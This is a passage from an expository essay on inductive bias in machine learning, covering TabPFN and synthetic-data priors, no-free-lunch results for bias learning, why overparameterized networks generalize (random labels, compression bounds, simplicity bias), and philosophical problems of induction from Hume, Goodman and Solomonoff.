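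It is hard to say how far Baxter's assumptions hold for language models. Nobody drew the tasks in their training text independently from a known distribution, and users may ask for tasks very different from those. The assumptions are easier to check in networks whose designers generate the training tasks themselves.

### Networks trained on invented datasets

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, makes predictions from tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses. It is a prior-data fitted network, meaning its designers write a program that generates artificial datasets, then train the network to make predictions on them.

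To make each dataset, the program invents a random structural causal model, a set of variables in which each depends on some of the others plus noise. It then generates a table from the model and picks one column as the label. The network receives some rows with their labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. *TabClustPFN* (2026), a paper that extends the method to grouping unlabeled data, reports that TabPFN's training repeats this for about 130 million datasets. After training, the user gives the network a real table, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

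The earlier urn example shows why this training produces something close to Bayesian inference. Suppose a program fills millions of urns, choosing the chance of red for each one uniformly between 0 and 1. A network takes the first three draws from an urn as input and estimates the probability that the fourth is red. After three reds, it scores best by estimating 4/5, the value given by Laplace's rule of succession. The network can learn this rule from the urns without anyone programming it. If the program put five red and five white balls in every urn, the same network would learn to estimate 2/7.

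TabPFN does this for tables. Its training pushes it toward a weighted average of the predictions of all the causal models its designers' program could have produced, where each model's weight is its probability given the data. The designers' choice of program serves as the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's estimates of its own uncertainty also depend on this choice.

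Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the version released in September, lists the sizes of successive releases. Prior Labs' *Changelog* shows no newer model as of November 2026. Some versions use separate networks to predict categories and numbers, so the table gives two sizes for those versions.

| Version | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
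| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 and 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 and 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. It leads TabFM, a similar model from Google, by 84 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. It leads AutoGluon, which automatically tunes and combines many models, by 130 points, or about 68% of comparisons, and takes a fifth of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were the usual choice for tabular data for decades, but networks like TabPFN now dominate the leaderboard.

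A model trained only on artificial data can outperform one that has also learned from real data. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that their network, without any tuning, outperformed a version of TabPFN-2.5 that had been carefully tuned and given extra training on real tables. They attribute this partly to a generator that produces more varied artificial datasets, but they also changed the architecture and the training method. TabFM's developers trained it on hundreds of millions of artificial datasets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

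These networks meet some of Baxter's conditions unusually well. The training tasks are drawn independently from one environment, and only computing time limits their number. Even so, 130 million tasks is fewer than his worst-case bound, which is about 1.6 billion for the smallest network in the table, with 7 million parameters, at ε = 0.1. The comparison is rough because Baxter's theorem concerns a different kind of network, but it supports his expectation that fewer tasks would be needed in practice than the bound suggests.

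The condition that new tasks come from the same environment fails here. Real tables come from hospitals and shops, not from the designers' program, so good results on them are evidence that the program resembles reality in the ways that matter. Where the resemblance is weaker, the networks do less well. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes tables whose test cases come from a later period than the training data, or from a new hospital or country. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but ordinary neural networks, carefully tuned and combined, still do best on the subsets with new periods, new groups or very large tables. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of its rivals on new periods and groups.

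Prior Labs narrowed these gaps partly by changing the generator, for example by adding artificial tables whose test cases come from a different group than the training cases. People therefore still supply knowledge by hand and improve it by trial and error, but they now supply it once for all tables. The knowledge is also easier to write in this form, because programming a process that produces realistic tables is simpler than deriving the best way to learn from them. A chemist can then use the same network for a subject its designers never considered. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies the two latest versions to explosives and similar compounds.

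### Transferring a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used artificial tasks to study how people learn language from so few examples. Bayesian programs can learn simple grammatical patterns from ten or fewer examples, but they are too slow for real text. Neural networks can handle real text but need far more examples, so McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network the prior of a Bayesian program.

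Their prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. "One or more copies of AB" is such a rule, and it allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program builds rules at random from a few basic operations, and rules with fewer operations are more probable. The network then goes through the following cycle for each random language:

1. Copy the network, and train the copy on some strings from the language.
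2. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's weights so that a future copy would do better on the test.

The cycle changes only the weights that later learning starts from. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 56 languages they had left out of the cycle. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian program, while an identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes.

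The preparation made little difference when the networks learned from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. The prepared network reached a perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts the next word, of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the standard one. The effect was often larger with less data. When small networks learned from one thirty-second of the text, the prepared network reached 51.2 and the standard one 57.4. The prepared network was also better at most tests of repeated structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resembles the repetition in the formal languages. The preparation helped most where the data left more undecided and where the new task resembled the old ones, as one would expect of a prior.

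The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In a critical reply, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network never received a prior, because a prior keeps influencing a learner however long it studies the data. The cycle produces only a good starting point, and McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network began to overfit and its predictions for new strings got worse.

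They also object that McCoy and Griffiths measured success on only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. One of the languages consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the frequent strings but could predict where a string should end only up to 38 a's. With 100,000 examples, it reached 45. The Bayesian program had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

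The network did acquire an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, since its starting point and short training made it favor some rules over others that fit the same examples. This bias sped up learning, but the criticism shows that it differs from the prior that generated the training languages. TabPFN's designers avoid part of this difficulty by training their network to give the Bayesian prediction directly, instead of hoping that a good starting point will lead to it.

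### Does the no-free-lunch argument apply to bias learning?

If a learner can get its bias from earlier tasks, it may seem that it no longer needs any assumptions of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this is wrong, by applying the no-free-lunch argument to whole tasks instead of single inputs. Suppose there are N tasks, each with its own function from n inputs to k possible labels. After the learner has seen m of these functions completely,

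k^((N − m)n)

sequences of functions are consistent with what it has seen, and exactly k^((N − m − 1)n) of them continue with any given function as the next one. The proof takes only a few lines. Give every possible function a number. The sequence of tasks is then itself a function, from a task's position to the number of its rule, and the original counting argument applies to it.

Suppose a learner in the oatmeal example knows the complete tastes of 100 people, all of whom dislike reeking oatmeal. If every sequence of tastes is equally likely, all 256 rules are still equally likely for the next person. A real learner would have only some examples of each person's tastes, so it couldn't infer any more about the next person.

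Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to show that selection can adapt a population to the past without preparing it for anything new. The model addresses a possible counterexample from evolution, which began with ancestors that knew next to nothing and produced animals that learn well. In the model, each creature in an infinite population has genes that fix a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Each day a number is drawn, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains every possible function in equal proportion, 1 in 19 creatures survives each day. After three days, all the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11, but when a new number is drawn on the fourth day, the survival rate is still 1 in 19.

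The outcome is very different if the initial population is slightly uneven. Suppose 1% of the creatures return every number unchanged, while the rest are random as before. On the first day, about 6% of the population survives. Random creatures die out so quickly that by the fourth day, the creatures that return numbers unchanged make up almost 99% of the survivors, and the survival rate is also almost 99%. Selection amplified this small initial bias but could not have created it. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real populations started out uneven because molecules form some simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

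Their result refutes the idea that a learner could begin with no assumptions and get all its biases from experience. It is consistent with Baxter's theorem, which holds for every environment, including one where all functions are equally probable. In that environment, no small hypothesis space contains good rules for most tasks, so the learner's average training error would stay high, correctly indicating that it would do badly on new tasks too.

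A learner that acquires its bias from related tasks still needs assumptions. It depends on its family of hypothesis spaces, which Baxter calls its hyper-bias. If the family contains only the space of all possible rules, bias learning is impossible, because the learner has no smaller space to choose. If none of the spaces suits the environment, the learner will choose a bad one. Baxter therefore says that some guesswork always remains.

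For the learner with 20 features, this guess was much weaker than the bias it led to. The learner had to assume that all its tasks depended on the same two features, but not that these were features 3 and 7. It also had to assume that the tasks came from one environment, so that it could learn about new tasks from old ones. Both assumptions could be false, and no number of past tasks can prove that the next one will resemble them. But someone who knows little about a subject can more easily guess correctly that its problems have something in common than what they have in common.

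## How do large neural networks generalize when they can fit almost anything?

According to the learning theory described so far, a learner should use a small hypothesis space, or at least one with a small VC dimension. Large neural networks do well on new examples without meeting either condition. They often have many more adjustable weights than training examples, and training often reduces their error on those examples to zero, which textbooks treat as a warning sign of overfitting.

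### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much large neural networks can fit. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one, so a frog might be labeled a truck. The random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. The researchers trained the same networks on the real and random labels, using the same settings for both.

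| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fit the real labels perfectly. With ten classes, random guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, so memorizing them was not difficult. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million training images and 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each, which comes to about 103,000 weights for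 CIFAR-10.

The size of the hypothesis space therefore cannot explain why the networks generalize on real labels, because the space and its VC dimension are the same for real and random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it doesn't help to suppose that training only ever reaches a small part of the space. If the reachable part were small, training error would stay close to true error, and a network trained on random labels would have made many mistakes on its own training set.

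Zhang and colleagues got the results in the table with the standard precautions against overfitting switched off. Inception still generalized, reaching 85.75% accuracy on real labels. Training on randomly cropped images and adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised that to 89.05%.

### A soft bias in a flexible space

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalization. A learner can have a hypothesis space that includes rules for memorizing noise and still choose a simple rule whenever one fits. His example is a polynomial with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers.

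A small example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose a learner fits a polynomial with powers up to 150 to three points on a straight line, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many such polynomials pass through all three points, including y = x, y = x³ and y = x¹⁴⁹. The learner chooses the one with the smallest penalty, and we can compare its choices under two different penalties.

| Penalty | Polynomial with the smallest penalty | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
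|---|---|---|
| Σⱼ wⱼ² (equal for all powers) | equal amounts of x, x³, x⁵, …, x¹⁴⁹ | 0.009 |
| Σⱼ 2ʲwⱼ² (doubles with each power) | 0.75x + 0.19x³ + 0.05x⁵ + … | 0.40 |

A straight line would give 0.5. The first polynomial stays close to zero over most of the range, then rises or falls sharply near the ends. The second is nearly straight. Wilson writes that the increasing penalty selects the line itself, but with so few points this is only roughly true, because squaring the coefficients makes the penalty smaller when the fit is spread over several terms. Both learners have the same hypothesis space and data, and both fit the data perfectly.

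The same polynomial can also pass through 151 points of pure noise, but the penalty is then very large. Wilson fitted a polynomial of order 150, with the doubling penalty, to two smooth curves and to noise. It described the curves reasonably well and fitted the noise exactly. We therefore can't infer from a learner's ability to fit noise what it will do when the data contain a pattern. This behavior isn't unique to neural networks. In earlier work, Wilson and Izmailov fitted CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, an older method whose prior favors smooth functions. It matched partly scrambled labels without error and still classified new images reasonably well.

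### A guarantee for compressible networks

The bound for finite hypothesis spaces contains ln|H|, so it treats every hypothesis in the space alike. Wilson uses a version in which each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof changes one step of the argument about choosing among many models. In that argument, every model had the same margin t, and its chance of exceeding t was at most e^(−2nt²). Here each hypothesis gets its own t, chosen so that this limit equals δ × P(h). The prior probabilities add up to at most one, so the limits add up to at most δ. If all hypotheses are equally probable, 1/P(h) equals |H| and the bound is the same as before. Otherwise the margin for a hypothesis depends only on its own prior probability,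 even if the space contains infinitely many others.

A natural choice is a prior that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. If a program can store a trained network in a file of b bits, the network gets a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵇ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b, plus a small correction. The table gives the margin for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Size of the stored network | Margin between training error and true error |
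|---|---|
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 24 percentage points |
| 166,000 bits (enough to record 50,000 random labels in ten classes) | 107 points |
| 53 million bits (1.65 million weights at 32 bits each) | 1,900 points |

Only the first row guarantees anything, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Goldblum and colleagues fit a network with millions of weights into so small a file by making all the weights depend on a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable numbers. Each weight is its random starting value plus a fixed random mixture of those numbers. The file needs to store only the adjustable numbers, which can be rounded coarsely. At four bits each, 2,000 of them fit in a kilobyte.

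Networks trained on real labels often remain accurate after such compression. A network that fits random labels cannot be compressed in this way, because random labels are almost always incompressible. The bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, while no measure of the hypothesis space alone can. Wilson cites a bound of this kind by Lotfi and colleagues, which shows with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues measured an error of 6.2% on the same dataset for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network.

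The bound holds even if the prior is wrong or the network did not use it in training, though a badly chosen prior makes the bound looser. The related PAC-Bayes bounds cover learners that pick at random from a group of good hypotheses. If 1,024 networks with equal prior probability are all good enough, the bound depends on the group's total probability, which saves ten bits compared with choosing just one.

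### Evidence that networks prefer simple functions

If a trained network fits into a small file, the theorem gives a good guarantee about how well it generalizes, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such a network. That has to be tested by experiment.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) made the most direct test, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations.) Their networks take seven bits as input and return one bit, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, few enough to study in detail. They set the weights of untrained networks at random 100 million times and recorded which functions came out. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of getting a function was roughly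 proportional to 2⁻ᴷ.

This rate matters because the number of functions grows with complexity at about the same pace. There are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20 bits, so a learner that picks at random among all functions that fit its data will almost always return a complicated one. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group are about as likely as complicated ones.

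Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simple functions by using larger random starting weights, which make complicated functions more likely in networks with a certain activation function (the simple function that each unit applies to its weighted sum). They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, networks with a weaker preference made far more errors, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. A learner with no preference did no better than chance. When the target was very complicated, all of them did badly. Weakening the preference also increased errors on small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because they changed the preference deliberately and saw the errors change with it, these experiments are better evidence that the preference helps networks generalize than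 the observation that successful networks are simple.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved a related result in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. It concerns very wide networks with random weights and the most common activation function, ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. For an input of n bits, the nearest input with a different label is on average at least

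√(n / (2π ln n))

bit flips away, when n is large. With 1,000 bits this is about five carefully chosen flips, and in simulations it took about n/3 random flips, or 330, to change the label. For a function picked uniformly at random, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

De Palma and colleagues also show that the "simple" functions random networks favor are those insensitive to small changes in the input, which are only some of the functions with short programs. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a very short program, but a random network almost never computes it because flipping any one bit changes its value.

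Goldblum and colleagues looked for a preference for simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas built from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and found that the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

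GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They used these models to generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
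| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from coin tosses by a statistically clear but tiny amount, so most of the trained models' preference for repetition evidently comes from their training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat the preferences of both the untrained and trained models as signs of a general bias toward low complexity, but in these experiments very little of that bias is present before training.

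Further evidence of a general bias comes from their image networks that learned from tables. Goldblum and colleagues also tried to combine two image networks into one learner that suits datasets of any size. GoogLeNet does well on small datasets, while a larger vision transformer (ViT) does better on ImageNet. The combined prediction is

c × (ViT's output) + (1 − c) × (GoogLeNet's output),

with a penalty proportional to c², so that the learner relies on the transformer only if this improves the fit enough.

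| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a penalty on ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two datasets and falls three points short of it on CIFAR-100. So a soft bias toward the smaller network worked well without a person choosing between the two. But Goldblum and colleagues trained the networks separately and then adjusted only c, so the experiment resembles automatic model selection more than learning in one large hypothesis space.

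### Does the preference come from the architecture or from training?

Zhang and colleagues suggested that part of the explanation lies in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They showed that when a linear model has more weights than examples, and many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, this method finds the setting with the smallest weights. So the method favors small weights, a soft bias that nobody deliberately built in. Many researchers have since looked to the training method to explain why deep networks generalize.

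Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues disagree that the training method explains why large networks generalize. They cite experiments in which networks generalized nearly as well when each step used the whole training set instead of small random batches. In another experiment, researchers drew random weights, without using gradients, until a network fit the training data. The networks they found this way generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson argues that weights that fit the data and generalize take up far more of the space of possible weights than weights that only memorize the data, so almost any search will find them first. Drawing weights at random is practical only for small problems, however, so this experiment cannot show whether the same is true of large networks.

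Mingard and colleagues take a middle position. In their experiments, training produced a given function about as often as they would expect from randomly sampling weights that fit the data. This suggests that the preference exists before training starts, but they allow that gradient descent may add useful biases. The table of random-label results also shows how much the architecture matters. The small Inception network and the fully connected one have a similar number of weights and both fit the real labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 points. That gap comes more from the specific bias of convolution than from a general preference for simplicity.

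Wilson's argument about the space of weights may also explain double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. The rise peaks around the size at which the network can just fit its training data. Beyond that size, every candidate fits the data perfectly, so the choice among them depends entirely on the soft bias. According to Wilson, adding weights then increases the share of settings that give simple functions, and the larger trained networks can be compressed into smaller files. He says it is still an open question why this happens.

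### Softening a symmetry

Designers can also give a network a soft bias on purpose. In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) turned strict symmetry constraints into preferences. They replaced each layer of an equivariant network with the sum

A(x) + B(x),

where A obeys the symmetry and B is an ordinary layer without constraints. Training minimizes the usual error plus a penalty that is much larger for B's weights than for A's. In their main experiments, a weight in B costs 100,000 times as much as an equal weight in A. The network therefore explains as much as it can with A and uses B only for what is left over.

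Finzi and colleagues tested this on three versions of each of two physical problems, one of them a double pendulum. The symmetry was exact in the first version and approximate in the second, for example because wind was blowing on the pendulum. In the third, the designers had built in the wrong symmetry.

| Symmetry in the data | Result of the softened network |
|---|---|
| Exact | as good as the strictly constrained network |
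| Approximate | better than both the constrained and the unconstrained network |
| Not the one built in | as good as the unconstrained network |

The softened network was never clearly worse than the better of its two rivals, which supports Wilson's preference for soft biases over restrictions. These were small problems, though, and the method needs the weights of both layers. The designer must also set the strength of the penalty, which *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls "a tunable dial".

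A network can also learn a symmetry without having it built in. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers can be closer to equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are designed to be equivariant, but the way they downsample images breaks the symmetry in practice.

### When simplicity is the wrong preference

A network's preference for simple functions should hurt when the function it needs to learn isn't simple by the same measure. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* Building on earlier work that had traced the preference largely to the ReLU activation function, they used a program to design a new activation function for each dataset. The program treated the activation function as a curve whose height it could set at about 50 points. It repeatedly trained a small network from new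 random weights with the curve fixed, then adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out examples.

For image classification the new curves brought almost no benefit. When the program started from ReLU, it arrived at a smoothed version very similar to one already in wide use. Researchers had apparently found a nearly optimal function by trial and error. Elsewhere the new curves helped, and the improved networks computed more complicated functions:

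- When the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new curves clearly improved accuracy on the same images.
- On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity differed from one table to the next.
- On 22 arithmetic tasks, such as addition with remainders, a single curve learned from all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

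In a further test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and during training either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit, the simpler clue. When only the photograph was informative, the network did no better than chance. A different activation function could make the network rely more on the photograph.

Teney and colleagues accept that the usual preference for simplicity works well on average. Their networks were small and plain, and larger systems may avoid the problem in other ways. TabPFN, for instance, learned its bias from artificial tables and now leads on tabular data. But the experiments show that a preference for simplicity, like any other bias, helps on some real problems and hurts on others. Changing the activation function was also enough to weaken this preference, which is evidence against the idea that gradient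 descent inevitably produces it.

### Does simplicity explain generalization?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations based on simplicity don't show why simple functions should generalize. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of the hypothesis space, and theorems connect a small space to a small gap between training error and true error, however complicated the functions in it are. The newer explanations refer instead to the simplicity of the one function that training returns, such as its small weights, smoothness or short description. They know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to generalization without a further assumption about the problem. They suspect that the word "simplicity" makes this assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

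Wilson's bound seems to be such a theorem, since it applies to a single function with a short description. They reply that the bound depends on a prior and is tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior. They also regard it as essentially a classical method, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training error.

A count of the short files supports their reply. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ files of at most 8,000 bits. Suppose someone had drawn up a different list of that many rules before seeing the data, all of them very complicated. If one of these rules fitted the 50,000 training labels, it would have the same guarantee of about 24 points. The proof relies on the list being short and fixed in advance, but not on its rules being simple. However, a list of randomly chosen rules would almost certainly contain none that fits, because the chance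 is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰. A list of small compressed networks does contain rules that fit photographs closely because of properties of photographs and networks that the bound doesn't explain.

The bound is also weak for networks that memorize mistakes in their data. Suppose 10% of a set of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. A network that fits them all has to store about 0.47 bits per example to record which labels are wrong. Its file therefore grows as fast as the dataset, and the margin never falls below 40 points. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels still learned from the correct ones, and got worse only gradually as the share of random labels rose. Wilson can cite the polynomial and the Gaussian process as models that behave similarly, but the theorem gives little assurance that a network trained on such labels will generalize.

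Wilson's bound and the objection are compatible because they concern different questions. If a particular network has a low training error and can be stored in a small file, the bound justifies trusting it on new examples from the same source, however it was trained and without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound can't be used to predict which problems will yield such a network. On that question, Wilson makes the empirical claim that real datasets tend to be compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues measured. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this may be so, but they want to know why. They suggest that the reason may partly be how people collect and standardize data, and that the explanation may differ between fields. The results of Teney and colleagues fit this last suggestion, since the preference that was nearly optimal for classifying images was a handicap in arithmetic.

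## What justifies one bias over another?

People usually trust a bias because it has worked before. Convolution has worked well on photographs, and a preference for short descriptions has worked well on many datasets, so people expect both to keep working. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that this kind of reasoning assumes what it is meant to support.

### Hume's problem

Hume's best-known example is bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we infer that the next loaf will too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and there are only two ways to argue for that assumption:

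- **By pure reasoning.** This fails because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can consistently imagine a loaf that looks the same and poisons us.
- **From experience.** Unobserved cases have resembled observed ones in the past, so they will in the future. But this step already uses the assumption, so the argument is circular.

Some philosophers accept that the argument from experience is circular. They point out that its conclusion is not one of its premises, and that the argument only uses the rule it supports. But bad rules can be supported in the same way. Suppose someone always expects the opposite of what has mostly happened. These predictions have mostly failed, so by the person's own rule they will succeed from now on. The same reasoning could be used to support anti-cross-validation, which picks whichever method has done worst. The philosopher David Papineau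 replies that a circular argument for induction only checks that our beliefs are consistent, and cannot persuade a skeptic.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of Hume's dilemma. The theorems rule out a mathematical proof that a learner will do well, but they leave open whether experience could show which biases are good. Hume's objection that such an appeal to experience is circular applies here, and the no-free-lunch result for sequences of tasks is a formal counterpart to that objection.

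Hume didn't conclude that people should stop making such inferences. He thought habit, a kind of natural instinct, leads people to expect what they are used to and may serve them better than reasoning would. In machine learning terms, he thought people have an inductive bias that does not come from reason.

### Goodman's riddle

Even if a learner knew that the future would resemble the past, it would not know what to predict. Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald observed after t.

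Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on the language one starts with, so "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colors, a speaker would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterward.

The earlier example from Ebtekar and colleagues, in which an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, has the same structure. With remainders after division by 19, the polynomials of degree three or less that fit these observations are

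f(x) = x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c from 0 to 18,

because the product is zero at all three observed inputs. At x = 0 the product is 9, so f(0) = 9c, and the 19 values of c give 19 different predictions. A learner that allows all 130,321 such polynomials therefore can't predict f(0) at all.

A smaller space does give a prediction. Among the 361 straight lines, only f₁(x) = x fits, and it predicts 0. Among the 361 cubics that start with x³ − 4x², only f₂ (c = 1) fits, and it predicts 9. If the three outputs had been random, each space would have had a 1 in 19 chance of containing a function that fits. Neither the size of the spaces nor their fit to the data therefore favors one over the other.

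Most people would still call f₁ simpler, but that judgment also depends on the language. Suppose someone records a "shifted" output, the ordinary output minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

| Input | f₁ | f₂ | f₁, shifted | f₂, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The three observations look the same in both notations. In the shifted one, however, f₂ returns every number unchanged and f₁ is a cubic.

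Ebtekar and colleagues built the second space to fit the data, which is a good reason to distrust f₂ here, because learning theory requires the learner to choose its space in advance. But someone who had happened to choose that space beforehand would have the same guarantee as someone who chose straight lines. A general preference for low-degree polynomials does not justify choosing straight lines either, because they fit some easily described rules badly, such as "0 for inputs below 10, and 10 for the rest".

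According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Goodman's riddle is about what induction is, whereas Hume's problem is about whether induction is justified. For a designer, the riddle means that "expect the pattern to continue" is a bias only when combined with a language that determines which patterns count.

### Simplicity measured by programs

The idealized learner that mixes the predictions of all programs goes back to a 1964 proposal by Ray Solomonoff. It is Bayesian, and its prior measures simplicity by program length, giving shorter programs more weight. It predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time.

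Its guarantee, that it never loses much more than any given short program, has a very short proof. Let w be a program's starting weight. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum over all programs, so it is at least w times the probability that this one program gives. If we measure loss as the negative logarithm of that probability, in bits, then

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the program + log₂(1/w).

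For a program of 100 bits, the extra loss is at most about 100 bits. If that program predicts the sequence perfectly, the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most about 100 times, however long the sequence is, because each such prediction adds at least one bit of loss.

Tom Sterkenburg's critical paper on the method, *Solomonoff induction*, describes two premises that could make it universal. One is that nature produces only sequences that a computer could generate, perhaps with the help of random numbers. This claim about the world may be false. The other is that any rival method must be one that a computer can run. The mixture then never does much worse than any rival, whatever sequence nature produces.

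No computer can compute the mixture exactly. Putnam's argument about the sequence that always contradicts a learner's guesses applies to every method that a computer can run, so no such method can match all the others on every sequence. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions ever more closely, but the user can't tell how close an approximation is. The user has to stop at some point, and any fixed stopping rule turns the method into an ordinary program that fails on some sequences.

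The method also depends on the programming language. Its defenders reply that a translator can turn programs in one language into programs in another, so a program's length changes by at most the length of the translator. That difference matters little over a very long sequence, but it can determine the prediction when data are few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f₁ takes 20 bits and f₂ takes 50 in one language, and that the lengths are reversed in another. A learner that compares only these two functions favors f(0) = 0 by about a billion to one if it uses the first language, and f(0) = 9 by the same odds if it uses the second.

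Sterkenburg also rejects two larger claims about the method. One is that it justifies Occam's razor. Mixing the programs with any computable set of positive weights gives the same family of predictors, even if the weights don't fall with program length in the usual way. The predictors are reliable because every program has some weight, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

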